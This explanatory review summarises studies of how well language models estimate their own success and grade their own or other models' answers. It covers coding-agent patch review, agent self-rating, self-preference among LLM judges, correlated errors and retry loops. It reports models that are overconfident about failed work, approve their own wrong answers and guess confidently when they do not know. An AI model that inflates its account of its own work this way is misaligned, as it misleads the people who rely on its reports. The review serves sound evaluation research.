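In the most direct comparison, language models were slightly worse at ranking their successes above their failures after seeing the finished work than before. Seeing the work shouldn't make a perfect forecaster less accurate, because it could repeat its earlier estimate if it learned nothing new.

Kaddour and colleagues made this comparison with 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks and succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of them. Other copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success. These graders could read the code and its history, but they couldn't change or run anything. They saw different amounts of the work:

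| Grader | What it saw | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The task and the original code | Explore the code, then estimate the chance of success |
| During the run | The agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | Judge whether the approach was sound, looking for signs of confusion |
| After the run | The task, the patch and the patched code | Review the patch, then estimate the chance that it was correct |
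| After the run, bug-finding | The same as the ordinary reviewer | Look for flaws, report them, then estimate |

Because one model did both jobs, differences between the stages come from the information and the prompt, not from differences in ability.

### Better ranking before the run?

| Model (actual success) | Stage | Overconfidence gap | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
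| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | Before | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | After | +0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, bug-finding | +0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | +0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | +0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, bug-finding | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | +0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | After | +0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
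| | After, bug-finding | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate was far too high. After reading the patches, GPT predicted a 73% success rate on average, Gemini 77% and Claude 61%. None of the nine Brier scores was better than 0.25, which a grader would get by answering 50% every time.

All three models had a higher AUROC before the run than in the ordinary review afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that graders with less information tend to discriminate better, but the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The researchers say that no single difference is statistically significant, but they find it suggestive that all three are in the same direction. If the stage made no difference, three independent models would all have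 a higher AUROC before the run one time in eight. These three worked on the same 100 tasks, so they are not fully independent.

The pattern doesn't extend to calibration. In the paper's results, only GPT was less well calibrated after the run than before, although the discussion of related work describes the graders in general this way. Claude's calibration error was almost the same at both stages. Gemini's was higher before the run, when its estimates averaged 99% and left almost no room to rate one task above another.

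Each model produced only one patch per task, so the design also leaves out the choice between several patches for the same bug, where seeing a finished patch should help most.

The estimates from before and after the run may contain partly different information. Taking the higher of the two gave an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, better than either estimate alone, but it didn't help Gemini and made calibration worse for all three models. Taking the lower estimate gave a smaller calibration error than the ordinary review, 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, but ranked patches no better.

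### The qutebrowser patch

Reading a patch might make an estimate worse through anchoring, where the grader fixes on a plausible piece of code and stops thinking about what makes the task hard. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with a task from the web browser qutebrowser, in which the agent had to add support for a new dark-mode option in the software that displays web pages.

Before the run, the grader gave a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was that the model had to get the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser project, without being able to look it up. After the run, a grader saw code that added the option, handled the relevant software version and seemed logically sound. It gave an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

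A grader can tell from the patch which name the agent chose, but not whether Chromium accepts that name. The grader could therefore see much more code without learning the most important fact. This plausibly explains how a review can go wrong, but one example can't show that anchoring caused the overall pattern.

High estimates for failed tasks were common at every stage. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

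### Losing confidence during the run

Scores given during a run would be useful if they fell when an agent was about to fail, because a supervisor could stop the run and save the remaining cost. In this experiment, the estimates fell on both successful and failed runs. The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model (actual success) | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
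|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

Confidence dropped over the course of 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Kaddour and colleagues call this a partial exception because the size of the fall was weakly associated with the outcome. But larger falls went with success, so stopping the runs with the largest falls would have tended to stop the better ones.

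Gemini's doubt was less clearly uninformative. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the runs progressed, but this result is based on only 22 successes.

GPT's calibration error also fell during the run, from 0.32 to 0.19, without any improvement in ranking. Success rates on this benchmark are low, so a general drop in confidence brings the estimates closer to the actual rates. On a benchmark where the agent passed 80% of the tasks, the same drop would have made calibration worse.

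The estimates jumped back up once the patch was complete, with Claude's going from 17% to 61%. The graders during the run saw an unfinished repair and were told to look for confusion, while the final reviewers saw a complete patch without the false starts that led to it. Either difference could explain the jump, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Asking the grader to find bugs

Ordinary reviewers mostly noted a patch's strengths and rarely tried to prove it wrong. The bug-finding prompt instructs the grader to look for problems, such as missed edge cases and gaps in the fix, before giving a score.

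A failed patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows the difference. The task was to include one more type of identifier in search results, and the patch added it to a list of default fields. An ordinary reviewer thought this matched how the code treated other identifiers and gave the patch 85%. The bug-finding grader followed the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%.

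The prompt reduced calibration error by 0.12 or 0.13 for every model and raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But when most patches fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate can also reduce calibration error, so the reduction doesn't prove that the graders found the bad patches.

To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on patches that passed and patches that failed:

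| Model | Fall on patches that passed | Fall on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The prompt only lowered GPT's estimates. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as they should if the graders had found real faults. But neither difference is statistically significant, so the prompt may have added less information than the table suggests.

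Simple recalibration reduced GPT's calibration error more than the bug-finding prompt did, to 0.01 compared with 0.30. The researchers used outcome labels to fit a curve that converts each ordinary estimate into a probability. They don't report testing the curve on tasks they hadn't used to fit it, so the error on new tasks is probably higher than 0.01. The curve also doesn't change the ranking of the estimates.

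The bug-finding prompt reduced false agreement between the models. Before the run, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Agreement among these graders was therefore a poor reason to trust a patch under either prompt.

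### Own patches and another model's patches

Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether the high scores came from models favouring their own work. GPT and Gemini each graded patches from both models, in a test with only 25 cases:

| Grader | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

A simpler explanation for GPT's 23-point difference and Gemini's 19-point difference is that both graders preferred GPT's patches. The researchers instead interpreted the first as self-preference and the second as the opposite. The preference for GPT's patches was probably partly deserved, because GPT's success rate on the full set of tasks was 13 points higher than Gemini's. Both graders were overconfident about both models' work, so favouring their own patches can't be the main reason for the high scores in this experiment,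 although the test is too small to rule out that it contributed.

### Agents that rate their own work

The graders in that experiment had not done the work themselves, whereas Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent to estimate its own chance of eventual success. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (commands or programs that an agent runs) per task. The agent gave an estimate after every call. After submitting its patch, it reflected on the work and gave a final estimate. The researchers told the agents that the evaluation was about the accuracy of their estimates, not about solving the tasks.

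For most models, the estimates didn't improve as the agents became familiar with a task, though the researchers had expected them to. The final AUROC was significantly higher than the first for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason before replying did no better than the others.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first they ranked tasks better, because they quickly gained confidence on the tasks they would solve. Then they slowly gained confidence on the tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Several of them ranked tasks significantly better again when they reflected on the finished patch, which suggests that being asked to review the whole result helped in a way that extra steps had not.

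Claude's confidence rose during the run in one experiment and fell in the other. The experiments differed in Claude version, benchmark and the grader's role. An agent reporting on its own progress has just taken a step it considered useful, while an outside grader told to look for confusion has a reason to lower the score. The change in confidence did not reliably separate success from failure in either experiment.

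#### Web research: little warning, then a useful final score

The strongest evidence for scoring finished work comes from a much larger experiment, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Five open-weight models each attempted 646 difficult questions eight times, for about 25,800 runs in total. They searched the web and read pages to find answers, and stated their confidence at every step.

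Halfway through a run, the models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.60. It was still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then reached 0.85 on completion. This late rise appeared for every combination of model and benchmark. Four scores calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their words were also weak at the halfway point, and combining them with stated confidence did not identify failures any earlier.

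A supervisor could treat confidence below 90% as a warning of failure. Halfway through a run, this rule flags 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the runs it flags fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate overall. At the end, it flags 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flags are failures. In line with this, restarting a run after a low final score gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting a run to make a new plan.

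The ranking was good, but the confidence scores were poorly calibrated. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34, which is still large.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to the agent changing direction during a run. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95% when it found the right person. Its early scores were for search paths that it later abandoned. Phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared in 87% of the runs on one benchmark.

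Before the last such change, confidence barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. This fits their explanation, but the agent would know more by then anyway, because steps after the last change are also closer to the end.

They also tested three of the models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | AUROC at 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | On completion |
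|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On computer tasks, the agents changed direction less often than in web research, and their early scores were more informative. Their scores still became more accurate at the end, so inaccurate reviews like those of the SWE-bench Pro patches can't be a general feature of computer tasks.

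#### Household tasks: a better verdict, but not always better confidence

Newer models show a similar mix of improvement and overconfidence. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in a simulated home, such as eating bread and then lying down, or cleaning a stain with a mop. In about half of the runs, the simulator introduced a problem, such as making the agent drop an object.

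Before, during and after each run, the model listed the requirements it would meet or had met, and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. For all eight models, the list was right more often after the run than before it. The models still tended to overestimate what they had completed, and their calibration errors after the run ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

The confidence attached to these lists improved less consistently: its AUROC rose after the run for five models and fell for three. This AUROC isn't directly comparable with the other measures because it concerns whether the model's verdict was right, not whether the task succeeded. For example, a model does well on it by correctly reporting a failure with high confidence.

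The models' estimates of their own progress also became less accurate as a run went on. At the start, an estimate of no progress was usually correct. Later, an accurate estimate required checking what each action had achieved and whether earlier results still held. In the late stages, the estimates were 11 to 22 percentage points too high.

These mistakes also affected forecasts of the final result. In one run, the simulator made the agent drop its bread. The model took the agent's empty hand as a sign that the agent had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's recorded hunger hadn't changed. When a model mistakenly reported progress and kept the same forecast, its confidence in the forecast rose on average, though by less than after real progress.

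### Questions with short answers

Seeing the finished answer usually makes scores on short questions modestly more accurate. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model rated its confidence before answering, solved the problem step by step, then was shown the question and its answer and rated its confidence again.

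| Model and questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

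The AUROC rose in five of the six cases, but only Claude's gain on mathematics clearly exceeds the measurement uncertainty. Working through a problem seems to have given Claude information that reading it did not. But on logic puzzles, Claude became less well calibrated after writing a solution. Kale suggests that extended reasoning can create false certainty.

This experiment limited answers to 450 tokens, which is short for a step-by-step solution to a hard puzzle. Some solutions may have been cut off, so the results for mathematics and logic might change with a higher limit.

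Kale's earlier paper, *Future Confidence Distillation*, also reports that models' confidence is generally more accurate after they answer. It doesn't independently confirm the result for GPT and Claude, because 11 of their 12 figures from before answering are the same in both papers after rounding, although the papers describe different sets of questions. The earlier paper also covers five open-weight models. On mathematics, their average AUROC rose only from 0.59 to 0.62 after they answered, and their calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.28.

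#### The same questions in Marathi

Kale repeated the experiment in Marathi, an Indian language, to see whether the pattern depended on English. Translating the questions changed the calibration error by at most about 0.05.

A separate set of 201 questions about local events was much harder for the models to judge. Before answering, GPT's calibration error was 0.42 and Claude's was 0.38, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56. After answering, the errors fell to 0.29 and 0.26, and the AUROCs rose to 0.58 and 0.62. Seeing their answers helped, but the models still ranked them only slightly better than chance. The local questions differed from the trivia questions in more than their subject, so missing knowledge may not fully explain why they were harder to judge.

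Annotators also sorted 200 wrong answers by type. When an answer contained an invented fact, the model's average confidence fell by only 8 points, from 84% before answering to 76% after.

### Training a model to score unfinished answers

All the scores so far came from asking models that had no special training for the task. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, trained models to estimate confidence at any point in an answer. To label a piece of text s, which could be a question or a question with part of an answer, they let the model continue from it k times:

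label(s) = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / k

If six of ten continuations from a question are correct, the label for the question is 0.6. If the model then writes a bad first step, and only one of ten continuations from there is correct, the label for the question plus that step is 0.1. A finished answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers trained the model to predict these labels from the text.

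The FineCE method was tested with three small open-weight models on six sets of questions. Scores given with the finished answer in view had a higher AUROC than scores given from the question alone in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, but the average gain was only about 0.02. Average calibration error also fell by about 0.02.

The scores didn't improve steadily as the answer grew. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the AUROC was 0.72 from the question alone, 0.67 after the first paragraph, 0.65 just before the last one, and 0.75 for the whole answer. Han and colleagues emphasise that FineCE can predict correctness a third of the way through an answer. But it often did about as well from the question alone, so that result is little evidence of what the first third of the answer contributed.

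*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to state their confidence before answering. On mathematics, programming and factual questions, AUROC differed little between these early scores and scores given after an answer. The early scores took about 10 tokens, compared with hundreds or thousands for the later ones. Training can therefore remove much of the advantage of waiting, at least on questions with short, checkable answers.

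### Why the results differ

In all the experiments on long tasks, models remained overconfident about finished work. The results on ranking differ between experiments, and part of the difference may be chance, since the one experiment in which all the models ranked worse after the run had only 100 tasks.

The most important difference is probably the evidence the grader has. A web-research agent may end its run on a page that confirms its answer or with only failed searches, and either is a strong clue about whether the answer is right. An agent working at a command line sees what its commands do. The graders of the SWE-bench Pro patches could only read the code, and incorrect code can look correct.

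Estimates of elapsed time also depend on the evidence available. In *AgentTime* (2026), agents estimated how long their finished runs had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps in the record, and by a factor of 5.38 without timestamps and other clues about time, even though it could still see the work.

Access to evidence doesn't fully explain how accurate scores are. The agents that Barkan and colleagues tested could run their code, but most still didn't rank their results significantly better at the end. The prompt also matters, as the bug-finding reviews and the Sonnet models' final reflections suggest, and so does training. A cleaner test of whether seeing finished work makes scores more accurate would give reviewers several patches for each task and let half of the reviewers run the code.

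## Why does a model that grades itself approve fluent but wrong answers?

When a model grades its own answer, the training that produced a mistake may well let it through a second time.

MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the reference answer that graders were supposed to use, written by GPT-4, gave 0. GPT-4 put the coordinates into the correct formula but turned a −3 into a +3, then explained the result by saying that the three points lie on one line. The answer is tidy and complete, and each step seems to follow from the last, so a grader has to redo the arithmetic to catch the mistake. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 of these reference answers in *No Free Labels* and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

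### Questions the grader can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a model's grading depends on its ability to answer the question itself. They corrected the bad reference answers and added 160 business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts labelled each answer, and 1,036 answers received a clear verdict of correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers three times: with no reference, with one the grader had written, and with the human-written one.

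The table shows how well four of the graders agreed with the analysts (higher is better), split by whether the grader had got the question right.

| Grader | Grader's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
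| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | Wrong | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Without a reference, three of these graders did much worse on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. Yi did badly on both. GPT-4o's overall agreement of 0.48 doesn't show the gap between the two kinds of question.

Human references closed most of the gap, while references the graders wrote themselves helped little. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts more with human references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. The analysts also had the human references when they labelled the answers, so part of the improvement may come from graders and analysts working from the same text.

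These figures don't show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges tend to be too lenient, because they are better at recognising correct answers than wrong ones. In its experiments, judges answered each question first and then used their own answer as the reference. Their verdicts improved when that answer was right but got worse when it was wrong, because a judge with a wrong reference can mark down correct answers.

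Newer judges make fewer mistakes of this kind. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports JudgeBench scores between 67% and 94% for recent judges such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

### Familiar wording

A model may also favour its own answers because of how they are written. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries without saying who wrote them, and asked which summary was better. If two models always agreed on which summary was better, and one chose its own over the other's 60% of the time, the other would choose its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models in the experiment.

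GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 that were better or worse at this, and found that the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The same was true of versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels.

Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labeled each summary with an author's name, sometimes the wrong one. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to choose whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, swapping the names made no clear difference.

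A model may prefer its own text without recognizing it as its own. A model writes by choosing words it assigns a high probability, so its own text is familiar to it, but text from elsewhere can be familiar too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites later work that links the preference to the text's familiarity, not only to the model family that wrote it. If that is right, text from another model with a similar style would get some of the same advantage.

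### Are the model's own answers better?

A strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better. Panickssery and colleagues couldn't settle this with news summaries, which have no answer key. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each of the eleven saw every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the model's choice depended on the order.

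The results partly support the more charitable explanation. Models that answered better also judged better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 in the three subjects. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer on competition mathematics were right, as were 95% of Llama 3.3 70B's. On the other two subjects, both models scored between 81% and 89%.

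When Qwen's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own in 86% of the mathematics pairs and 73% of the general knowledge pairs. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answers more than weaker models did.

The 97% is less reassuring than it looks because most of the seven opponents were much smaller models. A judge that has the correct answer in 95 of 100 pairs and always votes for itself will be right 95% of the time, even though it approves all five of its own wrong answers. The 86% matters more to someone who wants a model to check its own work.

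#### A comparison with other models' mistakes

Even the 86% doesn't prove favouritism, since a judge that can't solve a problem might vote for anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions on which the judge had been wrong and replaced its answer with a wrong answer from another model. For each question, they calculated

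excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

with the same better answer as the alternative both times. An excess of zero means that authorship made no difference. This table gives the averages for five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, the general knowledge test:

| Judge | Questions | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess |
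|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 42.5% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 47.1% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |

Even the largest model had a 43% chance of voting for another model's wrong answer, compared with 62% for its own, so most of that 62% had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues corrected for this across 37,448 comparisons with 16 judges and found that only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained.

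Individual models varied widely around that average. On the same test, the excess was 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Among the Qwen models, it grew with size. The excess was similar when the researchers used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, so the judge's agreement with those answers can't fully explain it. The wording or the style of argument may explain the rest.

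Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiment, using GPT-5 to judge which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than they favoured other models' inferior summaries. This weakens the 2024 finding of self-preference for these two models, although the new result depends on GPT-5's judgments of summary quality.

A model seems to approve its own wrong answers mostly because it can't detect what is wrong with them. Favouritism towards its own answers also contributes, mainly in some of the stronger models.

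### Length, tone and layout

Judges also reward qualities that a wrong answer can easily have. In their review of earlier experiments, Krumdick and colleagues write that an answer's length and tone strongly influence its grade. They cite a study that found judges gave too much weight to writing style and too little to correctness and safety. Chen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a program that gave the same reply to every request achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks.

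A rubric can make this worse by giving accuracy too little weight. If accuracy is only one of six equally weighted criteria, as in PEEM, a wrong answer that gets 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else averages 4.3 out of 5, while a correct answer that gets 5 for accuracy and 4 for everything else averages 4.2. The wrong answer scores higher even though the judge spotted the error. The evaluator can prevent this by capping the total when accuracy is low, as some prompt scorers do for other criteria, but a cap doesn't help when the judge misses the error.

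A confident tone is a particular problem because models often sound just as sure when they are guessing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing on a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

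These percentages exclude the questions that a model answers correctly. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions. The large differences between leading models suggest that a capable model doesn't have to guess often. A grader that relies on tone can't detect the guesses a model does make.

### A different model as the grader

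Using a different model as the grader removes any preference a model has for its own text, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

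Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies. Replacing one leading model with another as the grader may therefore add less independence than expected. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

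The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The resulting error in a model's measured accuracy is

inflation = P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, the other model answers 60% correctly, and both are wrong on 16%. The judge is wrong on 20%, so the model is right on 4% where the judge is wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of their joint errors, the judge wrongly approves 9.6% of the model's answers and wrongly rejects 4%, which inflates the model's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points (0.16 × 0.60 − 0.04). In the real data, each judge inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially related ones, and marked down stronger ones. A model that used its own answers as the key would get 100% if it always gave the same answers.

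An ordinary LLM judge reads the answer it grades, so it may notice a flaw in the reasoning. But judges that read the work may still share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, a decision model, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high effort settings. The judges were often stricter than the human raters, so shared errors don't always raise scores. The paper lists unstated conventions among the raters as one possible cause, so some of these errors may be problems with the human labels.

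A panel of judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each of three judges approves a wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority approves it 22% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 30% when they all make the same errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge.

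### Reference answers

In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, a human reference answer helped graders most on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that the benefit of a reference answer depends on the kind of output. The table gives a grader's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on correct and on wrong outputs. A score of 0.5 is chance.

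| What the judge saw besides the output | Short factual answers | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source text nor reference | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| The source text | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| A reference answer or summary | 0.92 | 0.55 |

On short factual questions, which the paper covers only in an exploratory run, the reference worked better than the source text, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. On summaries, the reference was useless on its own. An article can have many good summaries, and the reference led the judge to mark correct sentences as errors. Even when the judge also had the article, it seemed to rely mainly on the reference.

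A judge may also fail to follow a reference answer that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem in question answering. In practice, a company can pay experts to write references for a few hundred test questions, but it can't prepare one for every question its users will ask.

### Reasoning and a fresh context

Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length did so least often. However, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced some judges' excess preference for their own answers but made the Qwen models favour their own answers more.

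The two findings can both be right because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted all votes for the judge's own wrong answers, while Roytburg and colleagues counted only the excess over votes for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning can help a judge find mistakes in both its own and other models' answers without reducing its bias toward its own.

Another common suggestion is to grade in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that doesn't show the model that it wrote the answer. This should help somewhat, since models' stated confidence is higher when an answer is presented as their own. But Panickssery et al. and Chen et al. already gave their judges anonymous answers in separate prompts, and the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches were fresh copies that hadn't done the work. The preferences and overconfidence in those experiments therefore remained despite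 the fresh context. A new conversation also doesn't give the model any knowledge it lacked when it wrote the answer.

### Retrying until the grader approves

These errors matter more when software acts on the grade. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and its grader passes 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The software reruns the model until an answer passes.

Out of 100 first attempts, 36 right answers and 42 wrong ones pass, so 46% of the 78 passing answers are correct. The other 22 questions are retried until they pass, with right and wrong answers passing at the same rates as before. Anyone who watched only the pass rate would see it rise from 78% to 100%, but the share of passing answers that are correct stays at 46%.

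The general rule is

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right answers / pass rate of wrong answers)

Here the odds that an approved answer is right are (40/60) × (90/70) = 0.86, or a probability of 46%. Passing every right answer while still passing 70% of wrong ones would raise that probability only to 49%. Keeping the pass rate for right answers at 90% and cutting the rate for wrong ones from 70% to 10% would raise it to 86%.

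Even 46% is optimistic, because the calculation gives every question the same 40% chance of a right answer on each attempt. If the model is always right on 40% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, retrying never corrects a wrong answer. The grader eventually approves a wrong answer for each question the model gets wrong, and the final accuracy is 40%. Most real sets of questions fall between these two cases.

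#### Early tests of self-correction

In early work on self-correction, models also rejected right answers. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. One was to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Another was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. A separate call to GPT-4 checked each solution and wrote a critique, and the solver then tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

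When GPT-4 checked its own solutions, the results got worse in nearly all the tests, and more rounds made them worse still, because it rejected so many correct solutions. When a reliable program did the checking instead, the results improved substantially. Most of that gain remained when the researchers dropped the critiques and just gave GPT-4 the original puzzle again after each failure, so the improvement came mainly from the reliable verdicts.

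GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of these effects may be different for them. A reliable checker would still have an advantage, because if it passes no wrong answers, every answer it passes is correct, however often the model fails first.

### Training on the model's own votes

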